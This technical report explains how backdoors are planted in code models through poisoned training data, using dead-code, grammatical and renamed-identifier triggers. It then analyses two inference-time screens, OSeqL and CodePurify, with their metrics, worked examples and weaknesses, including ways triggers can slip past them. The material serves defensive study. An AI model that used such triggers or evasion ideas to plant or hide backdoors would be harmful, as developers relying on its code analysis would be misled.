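# Detecting and repairing triggered inputs to code models at inference time

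## What a triggered code input is and where a screen can catch it

Code models are neural networks that take source code as input. Some classify code, for example by predicting whether a function contains a vulnerability or whether two functions do the same job. Others write code, such as a corrected version of a buggy function. Developers usually start with a general model that another organisation has trained on a large body of code (CodeBERT and CodeT5 are common examples in research) and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of one task. Much of the data for both rounds of training comes from public repositories and benchmarks, and nobody checks every sample.

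An attacker who slips altered samples into a model's training data can plant a backdoor in the model. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its developers intended. Inputs that contain the trigger are triggered inputs, all others are clean, and the backdoored model is the victim model. Many papers call a backdoor a "trojan".

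Defenders can clean the training data, repair the model, or leave both unchanged and put a screen in front of the model. A screen is a program that checks each incoming snippet of code for a trigger and acts before anyone relies on the model's answer. This report focuses on two screens for code models. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) proposes OSeqL, which deletes one line at a time and compares the model's outputs. *CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that masks code elements with placeholder tokens and then fills in a replacement for the suspect one.

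### How poisoned samples tie a trigger to an answer

A defect detector, for example, is trained on functions labeled 1 for vulnerable or 0 for safe. The attacker inserts the same harmless line into some of the vulnerable functions and changes their labels to 0, leaving the rest of the training set unchanged.

Training then teaches the model to use whatever predicts the labels. In ordinary functions, the predictive features are those that correlate with vulnerability, and they are hard to learn. The altered functions offer a much easier cue, because the inserted line is rare in natural code and always appears with the label 0 in the poisoned samples. The model learns to associate that line strongly with the answer "safe". Clean functions do not contain the line, so accuracy on them barely changes, and a developer who tests the model on held-out clean code sees nothing wrong.

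Hussain and colleagues give an example from QEMU, an open-source machine emulator. One of its C functions allocates memory without checking whether the allocation succeeded, which makes it potentially vulnerable. Their poisoned CodeBERT model correctly labelled the function vulnerable. After the unused variable declaration `int capacity = 5333;` was added, the same model labelled the function safe.

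The attack does damage only if someone relies on the poisoned model. In the scenario that Hussain and colleagues describe, the attacker publishes the model in a public repository, and a developer uses it directly or through a code editor that has built it in. The attacker then submits a vulnerable snippet containing the trigger, the model fails to flag it, and the developer merges it. An attacker can also upload a poisoned dataset. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) points out that practitioners commonly download both public datasets and open pre-trained models for fine-tuning. The attacker therefore has to act twice, first by poisoning the training data or the model and then by getting a triggered snippet in front of the model. A screen works against the second step, for which a pull request can be enough.

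Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, define a backdoor as a pair of functions, and later work has kept this definition. The trigger operation *t* turns an input *x* into a slightly different input *t(x)*, and the target operation *r* turns the correct output *y* into the output the attacker wants. The attack on a model *F* succeeds on a given input when *F(t(x)) = r(y)*. In the defect detector, *t* inserts the line and *r* maps every label to 0. This target is static because the attacker wants the same output every time. A dynamic target modifies the correct output instead. For example, a model that describes functions in words might put "This method is thread safe" before its usual description. The evaluations of OSeqL and CodePurify used only static targets.

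### What triggers look like in code

In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) name three conditions that a trigger in source code must meet. The altered program must still compile. It must behave as before, so that tests and reviewers do not notice the change. The pattern must also be rare in natural code, so that ordinary inputs do not set off the backdoor.

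Dead code, which never runs or has no effect on the result, meets all three. The simplest form is a fixed trigger, where the attacker inserts the same dead code into every poisoned sample, as with the `capacity` line above. For a grammatical trigger, the attacker writes a small probabilistic grammar, a set of rules with random choices, and uses it to generate a piece of dead code for each sample. In Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's example, the grammar generates an `if` or `while` statement with a condition that can never hold, such as `random() < -100`, and one of a few print statements in the body. The model then has to learn a family of statements instead of one string. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi expected this to make the backdoor harder to plant, but found grammatical triggers almost as effective as fixed ones.

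A compiler can often strip out dead code such as an unused variable, but not code guarded by a condition it cannot prove false. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi note that the clang/LLVM compiler at its highest optimisation level cannot prove that `sin(x) < -2` is always false, and neither can JBMC, a much heavier verification tool for Java. An attacker can write any number of such conditions.

In identifier renaming, the attacker replaces the name of a variable or function with a chosen name everywhere it occurs in its scope. This adds no code, so there is no dead code for an analysis tool to find. The trigger may also appear on several lines, which makes it difficult to catch with a screen that examines one line at a time.

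### The three tasks, and the numbers that describe an attack

The two screens, OSeqL and CodePurify, were developed on a small set of benchmark tasks. OSeqL covers the first two rows below, and CodePurify covers all three. The counts come from Mu and colleagues.

| Task | Dataset | Attacker's chosen output | Training samples | Samples altered at a 1% poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Devign: C functions, labelled vulnerable or safe | "safe" | 21,854 | 218 |
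| Clone detection | BigCloneBench: pairs of Java functions, labelled clone or not | "not a clone" | 80,000 | 800 |
| Program repair | Buggy Java functions with their fixes | a fixed piece of buggy code with an infinite loop | 46,680 | 466 |

Clone detection finds code that does the same job as other code, which helps with maintenance and spotting plagiarism. Most clones in BigCloneBench are not copies. For example, Hussain and colleagues use a pair of Java methods that both hash a string, one with MD5 and the other with SHA-1. Their poisoned model classifies the two as clones until the unused declaration `int zoom_ratio;` appears in one of them.

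The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. For the two classification tasks, researchers compute it only on inputs whose correct answer is the opposite of the attacker's chosen output, so on Devign they insert triggers into the vulnerable test functions and count how many the model classifies as safe. ASR under defence is the same share with the defence switched on. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger, with or without the defence. For program repair, where the output is code, Mu and colleagues instead use BLEU, which scores textual overlap with the reference answer.

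The false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that the defence flags as triggered. A defence can have a high false alarm rate yet reduce clean accuracy only slightly, because the model may still answer correctly after the screen flags and alters a clean function.

A poisoning rate of 1% is often enough for an ASR above 90%. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned CodeBERT on the task of describing functions in words and measured an ASR of 100% at that rate for fixed triggers, grammatical triggers and triggers that adapt to the surrounding code. The undefended models of Mu and colleagues reached between 93% and 100% at the same rate on the three tasks in the table. But in *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a study of models that write the hardware description language Verilog, the average ASR was 45.51% at a poisoning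 rate of 1% and rose to 97.01% at 10%.

An ASR also needs to be compared with how often a clean model gives the attacker's answer. On the Devign dataset, the models of Mu and colleagues classify only about 60 to 63% of clean test functions correctly, so even an unpoisoned model calls many vulnerable functions safe by mistake. When Lee and colleagues trained CodeBERT on clean data and gave it triggered inputs, it produced the attacker's answer on 51 to 63% of them for defect detection, depending on the trigger, and on about 8% for clone detection. For program repair the rate is essentially zero, because a clean model has almost no chance of writing the attacker's exact patch. An ASR of 60% would therefore indicate a serious backdoor in a clone detector but possibly no backdoor at all in a defect detector.

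These baselines matter when judging the smallest attacks. With only 0.1% of the Devign training set altered, about 21 randomly chosen functions, Lee and colleagues measured an ASR of 60.6% for a fixed dead-code trigger, only slightly above the clean model's 56.7%. With identifier renaming, the ASR reached 89.2%, against 63.4% for the clean model.

### When to screen inputs

*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Defences that act before training find and remove poisoned samples. In the best-known technique, spectral signatures, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, computes its internal representation of every sample, removes the samples that stand out along the main directions of variation, and trains again. This takes a lot of computing time. Le and colleagues spent 1,260 hours on A100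 graphics processors to test 252 combinations of attack and defence settings, about five hours for each. A more important limitation is that cleaning requires access to the training data.

A user of someone else's model usually does not have its training data. Chen and colleagues say this is why defences applied after training matter for models that are already public. Some of these defences change the model, such as EliBadCode, the method in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024). It reconstructs the likely trigger from the model's behaviour, then trains the model to unlearn it. This removes the backdoor itself, which no screen does, so a defender who has the model's weights and the compute for extra training has good reason to try it.

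Screening is for the remaining cases, where the model is behind someone else's interface, the user must not or cannot alter its weights, or the user has no means to retrain it. It does not depend on how the backdoor got in, whether through a poisoned dataset or a tampered download. Screening is still fairly new for code. The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) lists OSeqL as a post-training defence and describes research on backdoor defence for code models as limited and at an early stage.

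A screen sits outside the model and leaves the backdoor in place. Any triggered input that gets past it works as the attacker intended, and anyone who copies the model without the screen gets the backdoor too. Until a triggered input arrives, a backdoored model behaves like a clean one, so a month without detections is no evidence that the model is clean.

An alarm does not prove that there was an attacker. Chen and colleagues looked for natural backdoors, trigger-like weaknesses that arise in normal training on clean data, and found them prevalent across 44 combinations of model, task and target output. They attribute these weaknesses partly to dataset bias. Certain identifiers happen to occur mostly with one label, and the model uses them as a shortcut. A screen that measures how much a single identifier affects the answer may well flag one of these. The user would still want to know, because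 the answer is unreliable, even though no attacker is involved.

### What the defender needs

OSeqL and CodePurify both assume that the defender knows backdoor attacks exist but not what the trigger is, which samples carried it, or how the model was trained. Neither method needs the model's weights or training data.

The defender must be able to query the model many times for each snippet, because both methods run the model on a separate altered copy for each line or code element. The Devign samples in the evaluation of OSeqL averaged 55 lines, so a function of average length takes about 55 extra queries.

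The model must also return probabilities with its answers. A screen detects a trigger by the large change in the model's confidence when the trigger is removed, and most of that change is not visible if the interface returns only a label. For program repair, where the answer is a sequence of tokens, Mu and colleagues use the average probability over the sequence.

Finally, the defender should have some clean code. Mu and colleagues assume a correctly labelled validation set, which a careful user would need anyway to check that the model works, and use it to set how suspicious a snippet must look before the screen acts. OSeqL can run without one because it compares a snippet's lines only with each other, but the user still needs clean samples to measure the false alarm rate.

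### After an alarm

A user can reject the flagged snippet, send it to a person, or repair it and let the model answer. Rejection is the simplest option for the screen, which only has to output a yes or a no. It suits places where refusing an input does little harm, such as an automatic check on code from strangers. Its drawback is that honest contributors have their code rejected when the screen flags it by mistake, and the harm to them grows directly with the false alarm rate.

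The other two responses need to know where the trigger is. Hussain and colleagues therefore say a defence should both detect that an input contains a trigger and locate it. OSeqL reports one candidate line and leaves the decision to a person, who checks, for instance, whether the line is dead code that the rest of the program never uses. Pointing to a line helps a lot, because triggers can be hard to spot unaided. Le and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people picked out only 4.45% of the samples poisoned by an attack that adapts its triggers to each snippet. But a person has to be available to check every alarm, including false ones.

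Repair, or purification, deletes or replaces the suspected trigger and runs the model on the result. In the QEMU example, deleting one line restores the correct answer. Repair doesn't need anyone on call, so it suits tools that run unattended. However, the screen may change clean code, or it may replace a harmless line in a triggered snippet and leave the trigger in place.

That last case affects how to read published results. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024), in their review *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code*, define ASR under defence as the share of triggered inputs that escape detection and also produce the attacker's output. This definition suits rejection and human review, where detection is enough to stop the attack. Under repair, a screen can detect a triggered input but replace the wrong element, so the model still produces the attacker's output, and this definition doesn't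 count that as a successful attack. Mu and colleagues measure the output after the defence has run, so they correctly count a failed repair as a success for the attacker.

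## Detecting a trigger by deleting one line at a time

A screen can search for a trigger by deleting parts of the input in turn and checking how the model's answer changes, a technique called occlusion. Defences for ordinary text used deletion before anyone tried it on code. The best known is *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which was designed for sentences.

### Deleting words and measuring fluency

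Qi and colleagues noticed that almost all backdoor attacks on text at the time inserted words or sentences unrelated to their surroundings. One attack used the meaningless word "cf", as in "I really love cf this 3D movie." Such a word makes the sentence less fluent, and a language model can measure fluency, usually as perplexity. Perplexity is low when the model predicts each word well from the words before it and high when it predicts them poorly.

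ONION uses GPT-2, a general-purpose language model, to compute the perplexity *p₀* of the whole sentence. It then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity *pᵢ* of what remains. The score of word *i* is the drop *fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ*, so a large positive score means that the sentence is much more predictable without the word. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the victim model. The defender tunes the threshold on clean sentences to find the lowest value that preserves accuracy, or sets it to zero if no clean sentences are available.

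Across five attacks and three datasets, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one point. Qi and colleagues found that, on a classifier of film reviews, the attack still succeeded every time ONION left the trigger word in place, no matter how many other words it removed. When ONION removed the trigger word, the attack success rate fell to 18%.

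ONION also deletes innocent words, mostly rare ones. In one clean review the word "soccer" scored 86.90, while the planted word "mb" in another review scored 86.88, so any threshold that removed "mb" would also have removed "soccer". These deletions do little harm in film reviews, which usually keep their sentiment when a word is missing. Attacks that insert nothing odd are a bigger problem. Qi and colleagues warned that ONION would struggle against triggers made of sentence structure or substituted words. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), two of the newer text attacks still succeeded on 98 to 100% of triggered news articles after ONION had cleaned them.

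### Why OSeqL queries the suspect model

The line `int capacity = 5333;` is an ordinary declaration in C, so a language model that scores fluency would probably score it as normal. It is useless in the QEMU function only because nothing later reads the variable. Real code also contains many rare names, the kind of word that ONION deletes by mistake, and deleting a single word usually breaks a program.

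Replacing GPT-2 with a model of code helps only partly. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) ran ONION with CodeGPT, which has the same architecture as GPT-2 but was trained on source code. The defender still has to run an extra model, which still measures how unusual the code looks.

Hussain and colleagues designed OSeqL differently from ONION because ONION looks for single words and needs an additional model. OSeqL deletes whole lines and measures the effect on the suspect model's own output. An attacker can make a trigger look natural, but it must still influence that output to work.

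Earlier defences had already compared a poisoned model's predictions with and without a suspicious word. *WeDef* (2022) describes two of these for text. BFClass uses a separate model to pick out suspicious words from the training set, then removes them and checks whether the poisoned model's predictions change. The other defence inserts a candidate word into 100 clean samples, treats it as a trigger if more than 90% of the predictions flip, and then runs the same check. Both work from a list of candidate words, whereas OSeqL tries every line of the input snippet. Another technique masks each token in turn, but Hussain, in the March 2024 poster *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models of Code*, objects that its scoring function depends on the model. OSeqL needs only a class and a probability from the model.

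### The algorithm

For each snippet, OSeqL goes through these steps:

1. Run the suspect model on the whole snippet and record the class and the score.
2. Split the snippet into lines at its existing line breaks and drop the empty ones. For clone detection, join the two functions into one text first.
3. Delete one line, run the model on the rest, and record the class and the score. Put the line back and do the same for the next one, until every line has had its turn.
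4. Apply an outlier rule to the list of scores, to find lines whose deletion had an unusual effect.
5. Discard every outlier that left the class as it was in step 1.
6. From the remaining outliers, report the line whose deletion moved the score furthest. If none remain, report that the snippet has no trigger.

The reason for step 5 is that the attacker wants the trigger to change the model's answer from "vulnerable" to "safe", so deleting the trigger should change it back. OSeqL therefore does not detect triggers that leave the answer unchanged. If someone inserts the `capacity` line into a function that the model would have called safe anyway, deleting the line does not change the answer, so OSeqL raises no alarm. The user still gets the answer the model would have given without the trigger, but does not learn that someone inserted one.

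The paper's pseudocode differs slightly from its text, which step 6 follows. The text picks the outlier whose deletion moved the score furthest, while the pseudocode picks the outlier with the highest score. For defect detection the two agree, because the score is near 0 when the model answers "safe", and deleting the trigger raises it. They would disagree if an attacker wanted safe code to look vulnerable. The score would then start near 1 and fall when the trigger was deleted, so the pseudocode would choose the line whose deletion moved it least. Anyone implementing OSeqL should follow the text.

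The method also relies on the line breaks in the submitted code, so an attacker could write a whole function on one line and leave OSeqL with nothing to compare. Running a code formatter on the snippet first should prevent this.

### Three rules for finding outliers

Most lines have little effect on the answer, so most of the scores are close together. Hussain and colleagues tried three standard ways of finding the outliers.

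The interquartile range rule finds outliers using the first quartile *Q₁*, which has a quarter of the scores below it, and the third quartile *Q₃*, which has a quarter above it. The distance between them, *IQR = Q₃ − Q₁*, covers the middle half of the scores. A score is an outlier if it is below *Q₁ − k · IQR* or above *Q₃ + k · IQR*, where *k* is 1.5 by convention.

An isolation forest repeatedly cuts the range of scores at random points and records the cuts as a tree. A score far from the others ends up alone after fewer cuts than one in the middle, so it sits closer to the root. The algorithm builds many trees and marks the scores that are easiest to separate.

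The elliptic envelope assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. It estimates their centre and spread, draws a boundary around most of the scores, and marks any that lie far outside it. Because each line has only one score, the ellipse is an interval.

Hussain and colleagues also ran a version that takes a majority vote of the three. None of the rules uses the absolute size of a change, which matters a great deal on clean code.

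### Two worked examples

Both examples use a poisoned CodeBERT model, the same trigger and the interquartile range rule. The first is the QEMU function, with the unchecked memory allocation on line 3 and `int capacity = 5333;` on line 6. With the trigger in place, the model classifies the function as "safe".

The outlier bounds for this function are 0.000075 and 0.001475, which imply quartiles of 0.0006 and 0.00095 and an interquartile range of 0.00035. The middle half of the deletions therefore left the model almost completely certain that the function was safe. Deleting line 6 produced the only score outside the bounds and changed the class to "vulnerable", so OSeqL reports line 6.

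The bounds here are so tight that a deletion raising the score from 0.001 to 0.002 would count as an outlier, even though the model would still confidently predict "safe". Step 5 is meant to handle such cases.

The second function performs a signed right shift and uses one of its parameters without checking it. The trigger is on line 9. This time the bounds are −0.349 and 0.663, which imply quartiles of about 0.030 and 0.283. A quarter of the deletions therefore raised the score to 0.283 or higher, so the model was much less certain. The lower bound has no effect, because a probability cannot be negative.

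The scores for lines 9 and 10 are both above the upper bound. A score above 0.663 means "vulnerable", so deleting line 10 also flipped the answer, although the trigger was still in the code. Step 5 cannot separate the two lines, so step 6 picks line 9 because deleting it moved the score further.

The second function also shows how the rule could miss a trigger. If the third quartile had been 0.42 instead of 0.283, with the first quartile unchanged, the upper bound would have been slightly above 1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no line could have been a high outlier, however much deleting it changed the answer.

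### How Hussain and colleagues tested it

The experiments used five models fine-tuned on poisoned data, each with between 110 million and 256 million parameters. CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5 were pretrained on code, while RoBERTa and BART were pretrained on general text. The tasks were defect detection on Devign and clone detection on BigCloneBench. The trigger was always a single line of dead code from a fixed set, such as an unused variable or an assertion that always holds. Samples containing a trigger made up 2 to 5% of the training data.

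The models came from a repository that three of the team were building at the time. *TrojanedCM* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2023) describes its poisoning tool. For defect detection, the tool inserts a randomly chosen trigger after a random statement in a C function. For clone detection, it can insert the trigger at a random place in either function or always in the first quarter of the second one, which gave higher attack success rates. The repository also holds defect detectors with a renamed variable as the trigger, but the OSeqL experiments left these out, so the results don't show how well OSeqL handles renamed identifiers.

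On defect detection, the backdoor attack's success rate ranged from 75% for CodeT5 to 87% for CodeBERT. On clone detection, it was 100% for the three code models and 61% for BART, but only 0.28% for RoBERTa, so the team dropped RoBERTa from that task.

For the triggered half of each test set, they inserted triggers into vulnerable functions and true clone pairs, then kept only the inputs that the model classified correctly without the trigger and incorrectly with it. This is reasonable, since a trigger that doesn't fool the model does no harm, but it also makes detection easier. Deleting the trigger line restores the clean function, which the model classifies correctly, so the class always flips and step 5 can never discard the trigger line. A triggered input can escape detection only if the outlier rule flags no line whose deletion flips the class.

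### What OSeqL caught, and what it flagged by mistake

The table gives the counts under the interquartile range rule. The fourth column leaves out alarms in which the reported line was only a curly brace.

| Model | Defects: triggered inputs caught | Defects: clean inputs flagged | Defects: clean inputs flagged, ignoring lone braces | Clones: triggered inputs caught | Clones: clean inputs flagged |
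|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 441 of 442 | 266 of 448 (59%) | 122 of 448 (27%) | 500 of 500 | 434 of 500 (87%) |
| CodeT5 | 408 of 436 | 294 of 448 (66%) | 115 of 448 (26%) | 500 of 500 | 396 of 500 (79%) |
| PLBART | 505 of 511 | 232 of 511 (45%) | 221 of 511 (43%) | 500 of 500 | 316 of 500 (63%) |
| RoBERTa | 626 of 631 | 399 of 635 (63%) | 295 of 635 (46%) | – | – |
| BART | 535 of 550 | 426 of 550 (77%) | 173 of 550 (31%) | 500 of 500 | 477 of 500 (95%) |

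OSeqL finds nearly every trigger in these tests and usually identifies the right line. On CodeBERT defect detection, it identified the correct line in all 441 triggered inputs it caught. The weakest result was on CodeT5, where it found the correct line in 396 of 436 triggered inputs, flagged the wrong line in 12, and flagged nothing in the other 28. BART was also somewhat harder than the rest. The best rate of correct identification under any outlier rule was 94.9% for BART and 99.5% for RoBERTa on defect detection (the paper's summary table swaps these two figures).

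Changing the outlier rule mostly trades missed triggers against false alarms. On CodeT5 defect detection, the isolation forest missed one triggered input, compared with 28 for the interquartile range rule, but it flagged 345 clean functions instead of 294. On CodeBERT clone detection, the elliptic envelope reduced false alarms from 434 to 325 but missed 60 of 500 triggered pairs, while the interquartile range rule missed none.

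Averaged over all the outlier rules, OSeqL flagged 55% of clean inputs on defect detection and 75% on clone detection. Because few snippets contain a trigger in practice, almost all of its alarms would be false.

Much of this is hard to see in the headline results, which Hussain and colleagues summarise with the F1 score. This combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of triggered inputs that the screen catches). *Finding Trojan Triggers in Code LLMs* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2025), a conference poster on the same method, reports almost 100% recall and F1 scores of around 0.7 or above. But half of each test set was triggered, so a screen that flagged every input would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. OSeqL's average F1 score on clone detection was 0.72, and with BART it was 0.68, hardly better than flagging everything.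 Its average of 0.78 on defect detection is a clearer improvement, though a modest one.

### Why deleting a line can flip the answer on clean code

The simplest cause of false alarms is punctuation. C programmers often put a curly brace on its own line, and deleting that line leaves code that no longer parses. The broken syntax may change the model's answer, and OSeqL then reports the brace as the trigger. Hussain and colleagues found that lone braces made up 39% of all false alarms on defect detection, and more than 90% of these were closing braces.

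Ignoring lone braces is an easy improvement. A single unmatched brace cannot be a trigger, because the program would not compile. With this filter, the average F1 score on defect detection rose from 74% to 81.9%. The filter also causes a few misses, because it acts only after OSeqL has chosen its one candidate. With CodeT5, OSeqL had chosen a brace over the real trigger in 10 of the triggered functions, and ignoring the brace turned those 10 detections into misses. Discarding braces before step 6 would let OSeqL choose the next most extreme line instead, which should recover some of the missed triggers but might also bring back some false alarms.

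False alarms on braces depend on the model as much as on C. On the same kind of C code, braces made up 144 of CodeBERT's 266 false alarms but only 11 of PLBART's 232. Such false alarms were also very rare on clone detection, even though Java code is full of lone closing braces.

Some of the remaining false alarms probably come from clean functions that the model scores near 0.5. The poisoned CodeBERT model is right on only 62.55% of clean Devign functions, so it is likely to be unsure about many of them. For example, if the quartiles of the scores for a clean function are 0.515 and 0.525, the outlier bounds are 0.50 and 0.54. If deleting one line then lowers the score to 0.48, that line is an outlier and the class has flipped, so OSeqL raises an alarm over a change of about 0.04. By contrast, deleting the trigger in the QEMU function raised the score from under 0.002 to above 0.5. OSeqL has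 no minimum size for a change, and adding one would remove alarms of this kind.

A flip can also be the correct response. Deleting the line with the unchecked allocation from the QEMU function removes the vulnerability, so a good model should change its answer. Two Java methods that both hash a string stop being clones if one of them loses the line that computes the hash. OSeqL can't easily distinguish a line that matters because of what the code does from one that matters because an attacker planted it, so a better model would not necessarily produce fewer of these alarms.

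This may partly explain why false alarm rates are worst for clone detection. Braces play almost no role there, and close calls are a poor explanation for models that are right on 95 to 97% of clean pairs. The pairs are also longer, averaging 68 lines against 55 for the Devign functions, which gives one deletion more chances to flip the answer. Hussain and colleagues do not explain the higher rate. It is still odd that deleting a single line can change a 95% accurate detector's answer on 87% of clean pairs, and this suggests that these models base their answers on rather little.

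The meaning of the false alarm rates also depends on which clean inputs were tested. Hussain and colleagues describe precisely how they selected the triggered inputs, but for the clean ones they state only that the test sets had roughly equal numbers of both. They do not give the clean inputs' labels or the model's answers on them. If the model classified most of the clean functions as vulnerable, someone worried about vulnerable code passing as safe could avoid most of the false alarms by skipping the screen whenever the model answers "vulnerable". If the model classified most of them as safe, the published rates are close to what that user would face.

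### Why a person makes the final check

OSeqL has a person review each candidate line because the model's output shows that a line has influence, but not whether that influence is legitimate. A person can often decide this quickly. For `int capacity = 5333;`, one search for the variable's name shows whether the code uses it. For a lone brace or a call that computes a hash, one look is enough to recognize a false alarm.

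The check is harder when the dead code is less obvious. A condition that can never hold may be difficult for a person or a compiler to recognise. Ordinary programmers also leave unused variables behind, so dead code is suspicious but does not prove an attack. A reviewer can still delete the line without changing what the program does, then run the model again.

Reviewers also have to check the false alarms, which for CodeBERT on defect detection means one line in 27% of clean functions, even after the brace filter. Hussain and colleagues did not measure how well or how fast people do this. A program compared the reported lines with the known triggers, so the results describe OSeqL's output before human review.

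## Detecting a trigger by masking code elements and measuring entropy

OSeqL works only on classifiers, needs a person to judge its candidates, and examines one line at a time. CodePurify, by Mu and colleagues, tests whole statements and variable names instead, and also works on models that write code. It runs unattended, so it must determine whether a snippet contains a trigger at all. It does this using entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread.

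### Two observations about confidence

Mu and colleagues start from `qsv_dec`, a defective C function in the Devign dataset. An attacker adds dead code as its first statement, and the backdoored model then classifies the function as safe. Each of the six statements is then masked in turn. When placeholder tokens replace the dead code, the model's confidence in "safe" falls by 0.68 and the answer flips. Masking any of the other five statements has little effect. (The paper swaps the meanings of labels 0 and 1 partway through this example, but the sizes of the changes are clear.) Since the original confidence could not exceed 1, the model's confidence in "safe" was at most 0.32 once the trigger was masked.

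Mu and colleagues attribute this to the strong link that poisoning creates between the trigger and the attacker's answer.

In the same function without the dead code, masking almost any statement noticeably changed the model's confidence. Mu and colleagues argue that on clean code the model relies on the meaning of many statements, so losing any one of them can alter its prediction. Masking should therefore produce one large change among many tiny ones in a triggered snippet, and changes of similar size in a clean one.

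One function is weak evidence for a general rule, and the OSeqL examples only partly support it. The QEMU function fits the rule, since only deleting the trigger line changed its score much. The function with the signed right shift does not fit, because many other deletions also changed its score noticeably.

The rule can also fail on clean code because, as with OSeqL, the correct answer may depend on a single element. Chen and colleagues give the example of `strcpy`, a C function associated with unsafe memory operations. In a short function with only one `strcpy` call, masking that call could cause a large change while masking each other element causes a small one, as with a trigger.

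### Which parts of the code CodePurify masks

CodePurify first uses tree-sitter, an open-source parsing tool, to turn the code snippet into a syntax tree. From the tree it extracts the statements and the distinct identifiers, such as variable and function names. It then makes one copy of the snippet for each of these elements, with that element masked, so a snippet with *m* distinct identifiers and *n* statements gives *m + n* copies.

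CodePurify masks every occurrence of an identifier at once. This matters for identifier renaming, because a trigger name left anywhere in the code could still activate the backdoor. Each occurrence is replaced with one placeholder for each piece into which the repair model would split the name. For instance, CodeBERT splits `updated_size` into `updated`, `_` and `size`, so three placeholders replace each occurrence.

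A statement is a complete syntactic unit and may span several lines. An `if` statement with a print call in its body counts as one statement, so CodePurify can mask a typical grammatical trigger all at once. It masks everything except reserved keywords, so `return updated_size` becomes `return` followed by three placeholders. Mu and colleagues keep the keywords to limit the loss of meaning, since replacing a statement, unlike consistently renaming a variable, can change what a program does.

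A small C function shows the result:

```c
int area(int w, int h) {
    int capacity = 5333;
    return w * h;
}
```

It has four identifiers and two statements, not counting the body as a whole. Each box in the table stands for one or more placeholders.

| Masked element | What the victim model receives |
|---|---|
| `area` | `int □(int w, int h) { int capacity = 5333; return w * h; }` |
| `w` | `int area(int □, int h) { int capacity = 5333; return □ * h; }` |
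| `h` | `int area(int w, int □) { int capacity = 5333; return w * □; }` |
| `capacity` | `int area(int w, int h) { int □ = 5333; return w * h; }` |
| the declaration | `int area(int w, int h) { int □ return w * h; }` |
| the return statement | `int area(int w, int h) { int capacity = 5333; return □ }` |

This design avoids some of OSeqL's problems. It does not depend on line breaks, which do not affect the syntax tree. CodePurify also never reports a lone closing brace as the trigger, because a brace is neither an identifier nor a statement.

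The elements overlap, however. If the declaration of `capacity` is the trigger, masking the name alone may also disable it, so masking either element produces a large change. Nested code makes the overlap worse. Mu and colleagues do not say whether a statement inside an `if` block counts separately from the block. If both count, masking the block also removes any trigger inside it, and the whole block could get the highest score. Someone reimplementing the method has to choose a rule. Preferring the smallest element among those with similar scores seems sensible, because it changes the least code.

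### The suspicion score

The suspicion score of an element measures how far the model's confidence in its original answer moves when CodePurify masks that element. Write *X* for the snippet, *Y* for the victim model's answer to it, and *Xᵢ* for the copy with element *i* masked. *M(X)[Y]* is the probability that the model *M* assigns to *Y* when it reads *X*. The score is

*Iᵢ = | M(X)[Y] − M(Xᵢ)[Y] |*

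For example, if the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.95 on the original snippet and 0.27 on a masked copy, the masked element's score is 0.68. Scores lie between 0 and 1.

For a model that writes code, the answer is a sequence of *l* tokens, *y₁* to *yₗ*. Each token has a probability that depends on the input and on the tokens before it, and CodePurify averages them:

*M(X)[Y] = (1/l) Σₖ M(X)[yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁]*

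For each masked copy, the victim model assigns probabilities to the tokens of the original answer instead of writing a new one, so the scores are comparable across copies.

Averaging over tokens could hide a trigger when the output is long. Suppose the attacker's output has 20 tokens and masking the trigger lowers the probability of the first token from 1 to 0. The probability of each later token is still calculated with the attacker's earlier tokens in place, so a model that has memorised the output may predict the rest with near certainty. The score would then be only 0.05. In the published tests CodePurify blocks most attacks on program repair, so either this effect is rare or a score of 0.05 still stands out because the other scores are smaller.

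In CodePurify, a fall in the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.70 counts as evidence of a trigger even if the answer stays the same, whereas OSeqL requires the answer to change. This helps when someone inserts the trigger into a function that the model would have called safe anyway.

The formula takes the absolute value of the change in confidence, so it counts rises as well as falls. This is hard to justify, because a trigger pushes the model towards the attacker's answer, and masking it should lower the model's confidence in that answer. If masking an unchecked memory allocation makes the model more certain that a function is safe, the allocation was evidence against "safe" and cannot be the trigger for it. Counting only falls would exclude such elements, and this would be easy to test in a reimplementation.

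### From scores to entropy

Entropy applies to a set of shares that add up to 1, and the suspicion scores do not. CodePurify converts them with the softmax function, which raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

*Pᵢ = exp(Iᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ)*

It then computes the entropy of the shares:

*H(X) = −Σᵢ Pᵢ log Pᵢ*

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 when one element has a share of 1 and all others have 0, and it reaches its maximum, log *N*, when all *N* = *m + n* elements have equal shares.

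If the entropy *H(X)* is above a threshold *t*, CodePurify treats the snippet as clean and keeps the original answer. If it is below *t*, CodePurify treats the snippet as triggered, picks the element with the highest suspicion score, and has a masked language model fill in a replacement. Mu and colleagues choose *t* from the entropies of clean samples and recommend *t* = 0.1 for defenders who have no clean samples.

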